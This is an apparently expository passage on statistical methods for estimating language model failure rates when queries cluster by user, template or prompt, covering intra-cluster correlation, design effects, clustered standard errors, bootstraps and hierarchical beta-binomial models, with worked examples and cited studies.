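Whether averaging over messages gives a higher or lower completion rate than averaging over users may depend on the service. When Hicke and Tomlinson compared groups of Bing Copilot users, they averaged within each day a person was active, then over that person's days, then over people. The more active Copilot users had higher completion rates, held more conversations a day and sent more messages in each conversation, so averaging over messages would probably give a higher rate than averaging over users.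 In WildChat, completion rose with activity only among people active on five days or fewer, so averaging over messages might not have the same effect there.

Weighting also affects how much each group of users counts toward the overall failure rate. Harvard University (2025) reports that adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages. A failure rate per message therefore gives that age group about as much weight as all older adults combined, whatever its share of users.

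A moderation team planning its workload needs the failure rate per response, since it will handle every failure, whoever received it. The average of users' individual failure rates better shows how well a service works for its typical customer, and it can reveal a fault that mostly affects newcomers. After an incident, a company that has to notify or compensate people needs the share of users with at least one failure. If the harm builds up with repetition, as it might when a model encourages emotional dependence, the number of failures per affected user also matters.

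The sampling method determines which average an evaluator estimates. A random sample of all responses estimates the rate per response, while picking users at random and taking one random response from each estimates the average of users' rates. An evaluator with a random sample of all responses can still estimate the average of users' rates if they know how many responses each user received, by weighting each sampled response by one over that number. This makes the estimate noisier, because a few responses from users who received very few can have most of the weight.

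## Intra-cluster correlation and effective sample size

The precision lost to clustering depends on how strongly outcomes in the same cluster agree and how many queries come from each cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this agreement.

### Defining ρ

Suppose each cluster has its own failure rate and p is the average of those rates. For outcomes that are either failure or no failure,

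ρ = (variance of the cluster failure rates) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is the variance of a single outcome. It is also the largest variance the cluster rates could have, which occurs when a share p of the clusters always fail and the rest never do. Chatfield and Farewell (2021), in *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence*, therefore describe ρ as the variance between clusters as a percentage of its maximum possible value. It is 0 if every cluster has the same rate and 1 if every cluster either always fails or never fails.

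In the saved-instruction example, every user sees either only failures or none, so ρ is 1. In the milder version, where 2% of users have a failure rate of 50%, the variance of the users' rates is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049. Dividing this by p(1 − p) = 0.0099 gives a ρ of about 0.49.

The intra-cluster correlation is also the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. Two queries from a cluster with failure rate r both fail with probability r², so the covariance of their outcomes is the average of r² across clusters, minus p², which is the variance of the cluster rates. Using r² here requires outcomes to be independent given the cluster, a condition stated in *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, and carry-over between queries violates it.

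Rates can vary widely between clusters even when ρ is small. Chatfield and Farewell consider clusters with an average rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.04. If the rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), the middle 95% of clusters have rates from 2% to 25%.

### The design effect

Take k clusters with m queries each, so that n = km. The n individual outcomes contribute np(1 − p) to the variance of the total number of failures. Each query also shares its cluster with m − 1 others, and each of those links adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total is therefore

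np(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of this factor. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent queries that would give an equally precise estimate. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes how medical researchers use the same factor to enlarge trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment.

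With 100 users, 20 queries from each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The 2,000 queries then have an effective sample size of 1,026, and the standard error of a 1% failure rate rises from 0.22 to 0.31 percentage points. With the milder setting from the earlier example, the design effect is 10.4 and the effective sample size is 192. With the saved instruction, the effective sample size is 100, equivalent to one query per user.

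### A ceiling set by the number of clusters

Collecting more queries from the same clusters helps less and less. With 100 clusters and a ρ of 0.05:

| Queries per cluster | Total queries | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1.95 | 1,026 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5.95 | 1,681 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50.95 | 1,963 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 500.95 | 1,996 |

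As queries per cluster increase, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds k/ρ, which is 2,000 here. Extra queries make the estimated failure rates of these 100 clusters more precise, but they provide no information about clusters outside the sample. The effective sample size reaches half its limit when each cluster has (1 − ρ)/ρ queries, or 19 here.

Some precision targets therefore cannot be met without more clusters. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes an effective sample of about 9,500, which requires at least 475 clusters when ρ is 0.05. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) derives the equivalent limit for medical trials. Below a certain number of clusters, a trial cannot reach the power it needs, however many participants it has.

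The ceiling applies when the correlation comes from hidden differences between clusters. Carry-over fades, so its design effect levels off instead of growing with m. In the earlier carry-over example, it levels off at about 3. A thousand queries from that user give about as much information as 340 independent ones, and ten thousand give about ten times as much.

### Clusters of unequal size

Real clusters are rarely the same size. The number of same-cluster pairs then depends on the squares of the cluster sizes, and the design effect becomes

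1 + (M − 1)ρ, with M = (sum of squared cluster sizes)/n

M is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen query belongs to. It equals the mean cluster size multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. M is larger than the mean whenever sizes vary, so using the mean in the simpler formula underestimates the design effect, as Rutterford and colleagues warn.

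Suppose that 10 of the 100 users send 110 queries each and the other 90 send 10 each. The total is still 2,000 queries and the mean is still 20 per user, but M is 65. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 4.2, so the effective sample size falls from 1,026 to 476, and its ceiling falls from 2,000 to about 615.

An evaluator could increase the effective sample size here by keeping only 10 queries from each user. This leaves 1,000 queries with a design effect of 1.45, for an effective size of 690. It increases because the full sample gives ten heavy users more than half the weight in the estimate. But the smaller sample estimates the average user's failure rate, so this is safe only if heavy and light users have the same average failure rate.

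Real traffic can be far more uneven. The Alibaba model received 90% of its requests from 29 of its 2,412 clients. If an evaluator wants to generalise to new clients, those 2,412 clients are equivalent to at most 36 that each send the same number of requests.

### Why ρ is small for rare failures

Medical data show that ρ tends to fall as an outcome becomes rarer. Gulliford, Adams and colleagues (2005), in *Intraclass correlation coefficient and outcome prevalence are associated in clustered binary data*, collected 188 values of ρ from a database of British general practices and 136 from a review of health studies. They fitted a line to each set and used it to predict ρ at different frequencies:

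| Frequency of outcome | ρ, general practices | ρ, health studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 40% | 0.075 | 0.046 |

The definition of ρ explains much of this pattern. Let v be the standard deviation of the cluster rates divided by their average. Then

ρ = v² × p/(1 − p)

If clusters differ by the same relative amount for every outcome, v stays constant and ρ falls roughly in proportion to p. A low ρ therefore doesn't mean the clusters are alike. In the general-practice data, v is about 0.34 at a frequency of 40% and 0.89 at 1%, so practices differed more in relative terms on rare outcomes even though ρ was much lower.

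For a rare failure, the design effect is close to 1 + mp × v², where mp is the expected number of failures per cluster. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and v is 1, ρ is about 0.0001. With 20 queries per user, the design effect is 1.002, which an evaluator can ignore. With 50,000 queries per application, each application produces five failures on average, and the design effect is about 6.

Large clusters have the same effect in hospital data. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* covers severe complications of pregnancy and childbirth, with an average of 354 women per cluster. Uterine rupture affected 0.3% of the women and had a ρ of only 0.005, but its design effect was 2.12. Eclampsia, which affected 4.5%, had a ρ of 0.023 and a design effect of 14.62.

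Chatfield and Farewell suggest that ρ will rarely exceed the smallest of p, 1 − p and one third. They get this rule from the distribution that spreads cluster rates as evenly as possible for a given average. At a failure rate of 1%, the limit would be about 0.01.

Language models can easily break this rule. A saved instruction or a working jailbreak can make nearly every response in a cluster fail, and in the saved-instruction example ρ is 1 at a failure rate of 1%. Chatfield and Farewell say that judgements of plausibility are tentative and specific to the application. Their limit suits clinics, because a rare disease does not affect every patient at any one clinic.

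Estimates of ρ for rare outcomes can also depend on a single cluster. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* reports a ρ of 0.027 for blood-related problems among 1,047 Australian family doctors. One doctor dealt with such problems in more than half of consultations, and removing that doctor reduced ρ to 0.011. Similarly, a test that missed the one template that always fails would underestimate ρ.

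### Measured values

Three recent language model studies report ρ, each for a different kind of cluster.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, tested whether models could choose the right maintenance action for industrial equipment. They generated 5,180 of their questions from 118 rules written by engineers, or about 44 questions per rule. Across 30 models, they report an average ρ of 0.896 among questions from the same rule, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of 127 to 133. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this clustering widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 percentage points to ±7.5.

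Their other results point to a much lower ρ. If ρ were 0.9, a model with 75% accuracy would score close to 0% or 100% on most rules, and the standard deviation of its scores across rules would be about 0.41. The actual standard deviation averaged 0.222, and only 7.3% of the scores were exactly 0% or 100%. That standard deviation implies a ρ of about 0.2, a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500.

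The intervals that De Silva and colleagues calculated directly from the rule scores support the lower figure. They averaged ±4.1 points, 3.2 times as wide as the uncorrected intervals, which implies a design effect of about 10 (3.2²). The reported 0.896 is probably the reliability of a rule's average score over 44 questions, which is much higher than the correlation between two single answers. Even with the lower ρ, the benchmark has only about a tenth of the information that its question count suggests.

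In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) studied whether models name a particular person when asked for a recommendation, such as the best estate agent in Warsaw. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 responses in clusters of 20, one cluster per prompt. An individual was named in 25.8% of responses. Within prompts, ρ was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Żatuchin applied this correction when comparing groups of prompts but reported an uncorrected interval of 24.1% to 27.6% for the overall rate. An effective sample size of 407 would widen that interval to about 22% to 30%.

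No single value of ρ fit the whole test. The design effect was 2.31 for Polish prompts and 8.86 for Baltic ones, which correspond to ρ values of about 0.07 and 0.41. The mix of topics partly explains the difference. In the Baltic market, models named someone in 55.8% of responses about real estate and 1.5% of those about insurance.

However, differences between known groups need not make an estimate less precise. Żatuchin wrote 40 prompts for each of three professions, so the balance of professions would be the same in any repeat of the study. Differences between the professions account for more than a quarter of the variance between prompts, and leaving that part out raises the effective sample size from 407 to about 540. An evaluator can get the same benefit by fixing in advance how many clusters come from each language, product or type of request.

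The third study concerns repeated judgments of a single item. Some evaluators ask a scoring model to judge the same item several times and take a majority vote. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge whether answers in the VerifyBench dataset matched a reference answer, with ten judgments per item. Across the models and three versions of the prompt, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the dataset's balanced split, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

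Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers, so the judges' ability to tell them apart did not inflate it. The remaining correlation reflects a tendency to repeat the same mistake on the same item. For the judge with the lowest correlation, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the effective number of judgments only from 1.81 to 1.89, and adding more could never raise it above 1.99. Larger models did not have noticeably lower correlations.

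Majority voting improves accuracy only slightly, if at all, when judgments are strongly correlated. In simulations by Zhang and Martinez, a single judgment was right about 86% of the time, and a majority vote over ten independent judgments was right 99.6% of the time. The vote's accuracy fell to 88.5% at a ρ of 0.5, and at 0.9 it was no better than a single judgment.

| Study | Sample | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
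|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Silva and colleagues, as reported | 5,180 questions from 118 rules | 0.90 | about 40 | 127–133 |
| De Silva and colleagues, implied by rule scores | the same | about 0.2 | about 10 | about 500 |
| Żatuchin | 2,400 responses to 120 prompts | 0.26 | 5.9 | 407 |
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 judgments of one item | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.3 | 1.07–1.81 |

These values are far above those typical in medicine. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research to inform study design* (2004) reports a median ρ of 0.010 across 1,039 variables, although the highest was 0.84. Queries built from one rule, or copies of one prompt, are much more alike than patients who share a doctor.

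None of the three language model studies measured a rare failure, so an evaluator should not use their values of ρ for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Chatfield and Farewell found that the spread of cluster rates carries over better between outcomes of different frequency when it is measured on the log-odds scale, where a rate r becomes ln(r/(1 − r)). With a standard deviation of 0.4 on that scale, ρ is 0.037 at an average rate of 50% and 0.015 at 10%, and it would be below 0.002 at 1%.

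### More clusters or more repeats

After a test, an evaluator can compute a standard error from the cluster totals without estimating ρ, but they need at least a rough value of ρ to plan the test. If sampling a new cluster is no harder than sampling another query from the same cluster, as when an evaluator samples users from a large log, the most precise design is one query per cluster, which makes the design effect 1 whatever ρ is. But such a sample provides no information about ρ, which the developer may need to forecast how failures will group in deployment.

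New clusters often do cost more, for example when an expert has to write each scenario. Let c be the cost of adding a cluster and s the cost of each query within it. For k clusters, the total cost is k(c + ms), and the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/k. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

m = √((c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

*Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies this formula to medical measurements. When each person costs 60 and each measurement costs 10, the formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per person. Calculating the study's total cost directly gives a consistent result, with four measurements per person costing 8,400, compared with 8,640 for three and 12,180 for one.

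Suppose a new test scenario costs $50 and each response costs $0.10 to generate and score. If ρ is 0.05, using 97 responses per scenario gives the largest effective sample size for a given budget. A budget of $10,000 then pays for about 167 scenarios and gives an effective sample size of about 2,800. The same budget would give about 200 with one response per scenario and about 1,300 with 1,000 responses per scenario.

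The evaluator doesn't need to know ρ exactly, because the effective sample size changes little near the best number of responses per scenario. Either 50 or 200 responses per scenario would still give an effective size above 2,600. A large error in ρ matters more, because the best number is 38 at Żatuchin's ρ of 0.26 but 7 or 8 at a ρ of 0.9. For rare failures with a low ρ, the formula gives a much larger optimal cluster size, but effective size is a poor guide when a test may end with no failures.

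Exact repeats of a prompt usually have a higher ρ than different prompts within one scenario, since they share everything except the randomness in the model's answers. Miller works through a case where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question K times multiplies the variance of the average score by

(1 + 2/K)/3

If the intra-cluster correlation ρ is 1/3, the design effect formula shows that asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so repeated answers to one question give at most as much information as single answers to three independent questions. A thousand questions asked four times each have an effective sample size of 2,000, half that of 4,000 different questions asked once each.

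Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, does not remove this limit. Miller shows that if the model always gives its likelier answer to a true-or-false question, the variance between questions in this example triples. The model then gets each question either always right or always wrong, so ρ rises to 1 and repeating a question adds no information. Lowering the temperature may also change the model's average score.

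Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the answers. If each question is treated as a cluster, their variances for a single model are ρp(1 − p) and (1 − ρ)p(1 − p), respectively. When two models tend to fail on the same questions, much of the data noise cancels out of the difference between their scores, but the prediction noise remains because the models' random errors are independent.

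Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the ratio was about six for two training runs from the same starting point. Averaging 36 answers per task in that comparison would cut the standard error of the difference to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

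These ratios don't apply to one model's failure rate, where no noise cancels. Wang found that accuracy across questions roughly follows a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy. This distribution has a ρ of 0.5, so the two kinds of noise are equal, and repeating a question any number of times gives at most as much information as two independent questions. More accurate models tended to have scores closer to all-or-nothing, which implies a limit below two. All of Wang's data came from tests of correctness, and the analysis did not correct for related questions.

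A developer can therefore learn a lot about whether a new version fails less often than the old one by running both many times on the same prompts. Żatuchin similarly points out that comparisons between the four models that answered every prompt are more precise because the models share prompts, so widening the intervals for those comparisons by the design effect would be a mistake. To estimate how often the new version will fail for users, the developer gains more from new prompts, and from new users and applications to supply them.

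## Clustered standard errors and the choice of cluster

An evaluator can compute a clustered standard error without a value for ρ. The calculation uses the number of failures in each cluster, so it allows for any pattern of correlation between queries in the same cluster. It assumes that different clusters are independent and that the evaluator knows which cluster each query belongs to.

### From cluster totals to a standard error

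Miller sets out the calculation for language model evaluations. Score each failure as 1 and every other response as 0, then subtract the average score from each score to get its residual. Add the residuals within each cluster, square each cluster's sum, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of queries, n. For a cluster with m queries and f failures, the residuals add up to f − mp̂, where p̂ is the failure rate in the whole sample. The clustered standard error is therefore

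√(Σ(f − mp̂)²) / n

where the sum runs over all clusters.

Take a test with 100 templates, 10 queries from each and 20 failures, for a failure rate of 2%. An average template has 0.2 failures. The result depends on where the 20 failures fall:

| Step | Two templates fail on every query | 20 templates fail once each |
|---|---|---|
| Residual sum, templates with failures | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
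| Residual sum, other templates | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum of squares | 2 × 96.04 + 98 × 0.04 = 196 | 20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04 = 16 |
| Square root | 14 | 4 |
| Clustered standard error | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Binomial standard error | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |

The binomial formula uses only the total number of failures, so it gives the same answer in both cases. The clustered formula also counts pairs of failures that share a template, each of which adds 2 to the sum of squares. Two templates that fail completely contain 90 such pairs.

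If the 20 failures fell at random among the 1,000 queries, 1.7 pairs of failures would share a template on average, and the clustered formula would typically also give about 0.44 points. The 0.4 in the table is slightly lower because no two failures share a template. That happens by chance in about one test in six, so the lower figure does not mean the estimate is more precise.

In November 2024, Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP and RACE-H, where each reading passage is a cluster, and on MGSM, where each maths problem is a cluster. The last column gives the effective sample size, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error.

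| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provided little more than a third as much information. These ratios come from 2024 models' scores on those tests and could be quite different for a newer model that rarely fails.

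To compare two models on the same queries, an evaluator applies the same steps to the difference between their scores on each query. Miller also recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions, so that readers can judge how much information a large number of questions provides.

### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap draws new samples from the original one to estimate how much a result would vary. In a cluster bootstrap, the evaluator draws whole clusters, because drawing single queries would break them up. The evaluator draws at random, with replacement, until there are as many clusters as in the original sample, then calculates the new sample's failure rate. The evaluator repeats this process several thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates is the standard error, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is a 95% confidence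 interval.

When two of the 100 templates fail completely, the bootstrap standard error is 1.4 points, the same as the formula gives. The percentile interval runs from 0% to 5%. Adding and subtracting 1.96 clustered standard errors gives −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for quantities with no convenient formula, such as the failure rate of the median user. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that includes a cluster bootstrap. The paper attributes Miller's threefold ratio to repeated answers to the same question, but the ratio came from DROP, where different questions share a passage.

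Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, propose a cluster bootstrap in which each cluster is one question with its rephrasings. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from average accuracy across the rephrasings, and the largest gaps were about 15 percentage points. No standard error formula or bootstrap could have revealed those gaps using only results from the original wording.

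### Few clusters and unequal clusters

Both methods tend to understate the error when clusters are few or very unequal in size. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that a single cluster gives a very poor estimate of its own variance, so the method works only by averaging over many clusters. Its accuracy therefore depends on the number of clusters, however many queries each one contains. They say that "few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 clusters, depending on the situation, even when the clusters are equal in size.

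The estimate is also too low on average, because it uses residuals from the sample mean, which each cluster pulls towards itself. With G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance averages (G − 1)/G of the true variance. Statistical software usually corrects this by multiplying the estimate by G/(G − 1). Miller's formula omits the correction, which would raise the standard error by 0.5% with 100 templates and by 12% with five. The cluster bootstrap has the same bias.

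The correction is too small when one cluster is much larger than the rest. Suppose one customer sends half the queries in a sample and 50 others send 1% each. The large customer pulls the mean halfway towards its own failure rate, so its residual is half as large as it should be and its squared residual is a quarter as large. If failure rates vary between customers but not with their size, and each customer sends enough queries to measure its rate well, the corrected variance averages about 28% of the true value, which makes the standard error little more than half what it should be. *Pitfalls When Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* reports that standard errors tend to be too small when cluster sizes vary a lot.

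The jackknife instead measures how far the estimate moves when the evaluator leaves out each cluster in turn. Leaving out the large customer moves the estimate to the other customers' average, which restores the missing half of the residual. In this example, the jackknife variance is correct on average to within 1%. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, report that tests based on the jackknife are typically the most reliable of three common versions, although sometimes too cautious. They also suggest publishing the estimates that leave out each cluster, because these show whether a single cluster drives the result. Here the large customer does, and the jackknife variance, though correct on average, depends almost entirely on comparing that customer with everyone else.

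Rare failures can cause the same problem in a test with many clusters. If 2% of all templates always fail and the rest never do, a test of 100 templates will include two failing templates on average. The 95% interval from the clustered standard error contains the true rate in only 87% of such tests, compared with 46% for the binomial interval. Nearly all of the clustered interval's misses come from the 13% of tests that include no failing template and so give a standard error of 0.

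MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, warns that nobody can know when the number of clusters is large enough, because other features of the sample can matter greatly. For rare failures, one such feature is the number of clusters that contain any failures. If only two of 100 templates produced any failures, the standard error may be unreliable. A hierarchical model is another option then, but it requires stronger assumptions.

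Comparisons across models often have few clusters, because each model counts as one. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that with 11 to 20 models, significance tests that should have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

### Nested and crossed groups

When clusters are nested, as templates are within applications, an evaluator has to choose which level to cluster at. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that grouping too finely makes intervals too narrow, while grouping too coarsely makes them wider than necessary and leaves fewer clusters. One common rule is to use the coarsest feasible grouping. A more cautious rule is to calculate the standard error at each level and use the largest.

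The two rules can disagree. Suppose the 100 templates belong to 10 applications with 10 templates each, and two templates fail completely. Grouping by application, with the correction for few clusters, gives a standard error of 2.0 points if both failing templates belong to the same application and 1.3 points if they don't. Grouping by template gives 1.4 points either way. The coarser grouping gives the smaller standard error in the second case, and with only 10 clusters, the standard error from grouping by application depends heavily on which application a single template belongs to.

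Choosing the wrong group matters even more when users and templates are crossed. In the earlier example, 100 users each send the same five templates once. If one template fails every time, the failure rate is 20% and every user has exactly one failure. Each user's residuals then add up to zero, so the standard error clustered by user is 0. Clustering by template gives a standard error of 20 percentage points after the correction for few clusters. Two-way clustering adds the user and template variances, then subtracts the variance from grouping by each combination of user and template, which would otherwise count twice. It also gives about 20 points here.

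### Clusters and strata

The correct standard error could be either 0 or 20 points, depending on where the five templates came from. If an evaluator picked them at random from thousands, another five might include no failing templates or three, so the observed 20% is a poor estimate of the service's failure rate. If the product has only these five templates and every user sends each one equally often, a new sample of users would send the same five, and the failure rate would again be close to 20%.

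*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that, for an average, the need to cluster depends on how the evaluator drew the sample, not on whether outcomes in the same cluster are correlated. A random sample of individuals from the whole population of interest needs no adjustment, however similar the members of a cluster are. Clustering the standard errors anyway makes the interval too wide, sometimes by a large margin.

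They also point out that the sample cannot show whether the population contains other clusters. In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) illustrated this with a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 groups. The treatment effect was +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the other half. The researchers repeatedly estimated the average effect from a random 1% of the population. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, as they should, but the clustered standard error was about seven times as large as the ordinary one, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect virtually every time.

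If the 100 groups had been randomly selected from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been the right one. The evaluator can't tell from the data which situation applies, and so has to know how the groups were chosen.

MacKinnon and colleagues instead treat the data as one outcome of a process that could have produced others. On that view, uncertainty about the process can remain even when the data include every cluster. The disagreement matters for deployment forecasts because next month's traffic is not a sample from last month's log. For each source of queries, an evaluator has to decide whether the forecast is about that same source or others like it.

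Clusters drawn at random from many add uncertainty because the deployment will contain clusters that the test missed. A stratum is a part of the population with a fixed share of the total, such as a known application with a stable share of traffic. Differences between strata add no uncertainty if the evaluator samples each stratum in proportion to its share.

The standard error also depends on what share of the service's templates the evaluator has sampled. In the example with two failing templates out of 100, suppose that all templates receive equal traffic and that each one either always fails or never does. If the service has thousands of templates, the standard error is 1.4 points. If it has only 200, the evaluator has already seen half of them, and the standard error falls to 1.0. If the 100 templates are the entire service, it falls to 0.

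### One customer with half the traffic

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 queries, one customer sent 5,000 and 5,000 other customers sent one each. The model failed on 150 of the large customer's queries (3%) and 50 of the other queries (1%), for an overall failure rate of 2%.

| How the evaluator treats the large customer | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Ignores the grouping | 0.14 points |
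| As a stratum with half the traffic | 0.14 points |
| As one cluster among 5,001 | 0.50 points |

If the large customer keeps sending half the traffic and using the model in the same way, 0.14 is right and clustering by customer makes the interval 3.6 times too wide. The model still fails more often for this customer than for the others, but the customer's contribution to next month's failures is predictable.

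If another large customer might replace this one, 0.14 is much too small. But 0.50 isn't reliable either, because one large customer provides almost no evidence about how large customers differ. That customer accounts for 2,500 of the 2,550 in the sum of squares, so the result depends almost entirely on a single residual, which is probably too small because the customer pulls the mean towards itself.

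Reporting the two rates separately is more useful. With 95% intervals, they are 3.0% ± 0.5 points for the large customer and 1.0% ± 0.3 points for the rest. A reader can then combine them for any expected mix. If the large customer's share falls to 20%, the forecast is 1.4%, and if that customer leaves without a replacement, the forecast is 1.0%.

These intervals treat the large customer's 5,000 queries as independent. But the queries may come from a few templates or a few hundred employees, and those could change even if the customer stays. In that case, the evaluator should calculate a clustered standard error within the stratum, measuring residuals from the stratum's own failure rate.

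### One query per user

Sampled queries can be nearly independent even when the traffic they come from is strongly clustered. Suppose a million users each send 100 queries, and failures on two queries from the same user have a correlation of 0.5. Clustering multiplies the variance of the service's total number of failures by 50.5. But a random sample of 2,000 queries contains only about two pairs from the same user, so clustering raises the variance of the estimated failure rate by about 0.1%. Abadie and colleagues likewise note that clustering matters little when two sampled units are unlikely to share a cluster.

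An evaluator can remove even those two pairs by taking one query from each sampled user. Clustering by user then doesn't change the standard error, even for a forecast about new users. But the sample could still contain hundreds of queries from one template, and the evaluator would then need to cluster by template.

Clustering barely changes the standard error when almost every group contains a single observation. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, grouped the Chatbot Arena votes on each pair of models by prompt and compared the clustered standard error with the ordinary one. The median ratio was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, excluding ties, more than 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, and only one contained two.

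When every group has one member, the clustered and ordinary formulas are essentially the same, so the ratio had to be close to 1. Lee's result shows that clustering by prompt was unnecessary for these comparisons, but not that two votes on the same prompt would be unrelated. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena prompts often repeat. Lee's grouping might have missed those repeats because it used Arena's question ID, which might differ when different people submit the same text. The two findings are also compatible if the repeats mostly involve different pairs of models.

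Lee did not cluster by voter, although one person's taste could link votes on many different prompts. Even a very small correlation can matter if it links all the votes, and grouping by prompt would not reveal it. Lee calculates that when 55% of voters prefer one model, detecting the preference 90% of the time takes 1,051 independent votes. A correlation of 0.0001 between every pair of votes raises this to 1,174, and at 0.001 no number of votes is enough.

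### Missing account identifiers

A company may remove account identifiers from a log before evaluators see it, to protect users' privacy. Evaluators then can't tell whether 20 failures came from 20 people or from one, and can't cluster by user. If conversation identifiers remain, evaluators can cluster by conversation, but this misses any correlation between a user's separate conversations.

The company can avoid this problem by sampling one query per user before it removes the identifiers, or by replacing each account name with a random code. It could also keep all user-level data to itself and do part of the calculation. Expanding the square in the clustered formula gives

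Σf² − 2p̂Σfm + p̂²Σm²

so the evaluator needs only three totals across users: the sums of f², fm and m². None of them is a record of an individual user.

Even without those totals, a limit on queries per user caps how much clustering can increase the standard error. If no user contributes more than four queries to the sample, the standard error from Miller's formula can be at most twice the binomial one, because perfect agreement within groups of four multiplies the variance by four. With a limit of 100, it could be up to ten times as large.

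## Hierarchical models of failure rates

A hierarchical model gives each cluster (here, an application) its own failure rate and treats those rates as draws from a common distribution, which the evaluator estimates from the test. The model can then estimate how much failure rates differ between applications and what rate to expect from a new one. A clustered standard error measures only how precisely the test estimates the average failure rate.

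### The beta-binomial model

The simplest version for failure counts is the beta-binomial model. Each cluster's failure rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and each of the cluster's m queries then fails independently at that rate. The probability of f failures in a cluster is

C(m, f) × B(a + f, b + m − f) / B(a, b)

where C(m, f) is the number of ways to choose f queries out of m, and B is the beta function, a standard integral that statistical software computes. An evaluator can estimate a and b by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable.

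The average failure rate is p = a/(a + b). The variance of the cluster rates is p(1 − p)/(a + b + 1), so the intra-cluster correlation is

ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

With a failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.05, a + b = 19, so a = 0.19 and b = 18.81. For clusters of equal size, the model gives the same design effect as before, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The order of failures within a cluster makes no difference in this model, so it can't represent carry-over. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption and restricts its method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. According to the paper, long conversations and agents with memory need a different kind of model.

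### Partial pooling

Suppose two applications have each failed on 10% of their test queries. The first failed on 1 of 10 and the second on 100 of 1,000. An evaluator who looked at each application separately would estimate 10% for both, and one who ignored the differences between applications would give both the overall rate of 1%. The beta-binomial model gives an estimate between these extremes:

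(a + f)/(a + b + m)

With the values above, this is 1.19/29, or 4.1%, for the first application and 100.19/1,019, or 9.8%, for the second.

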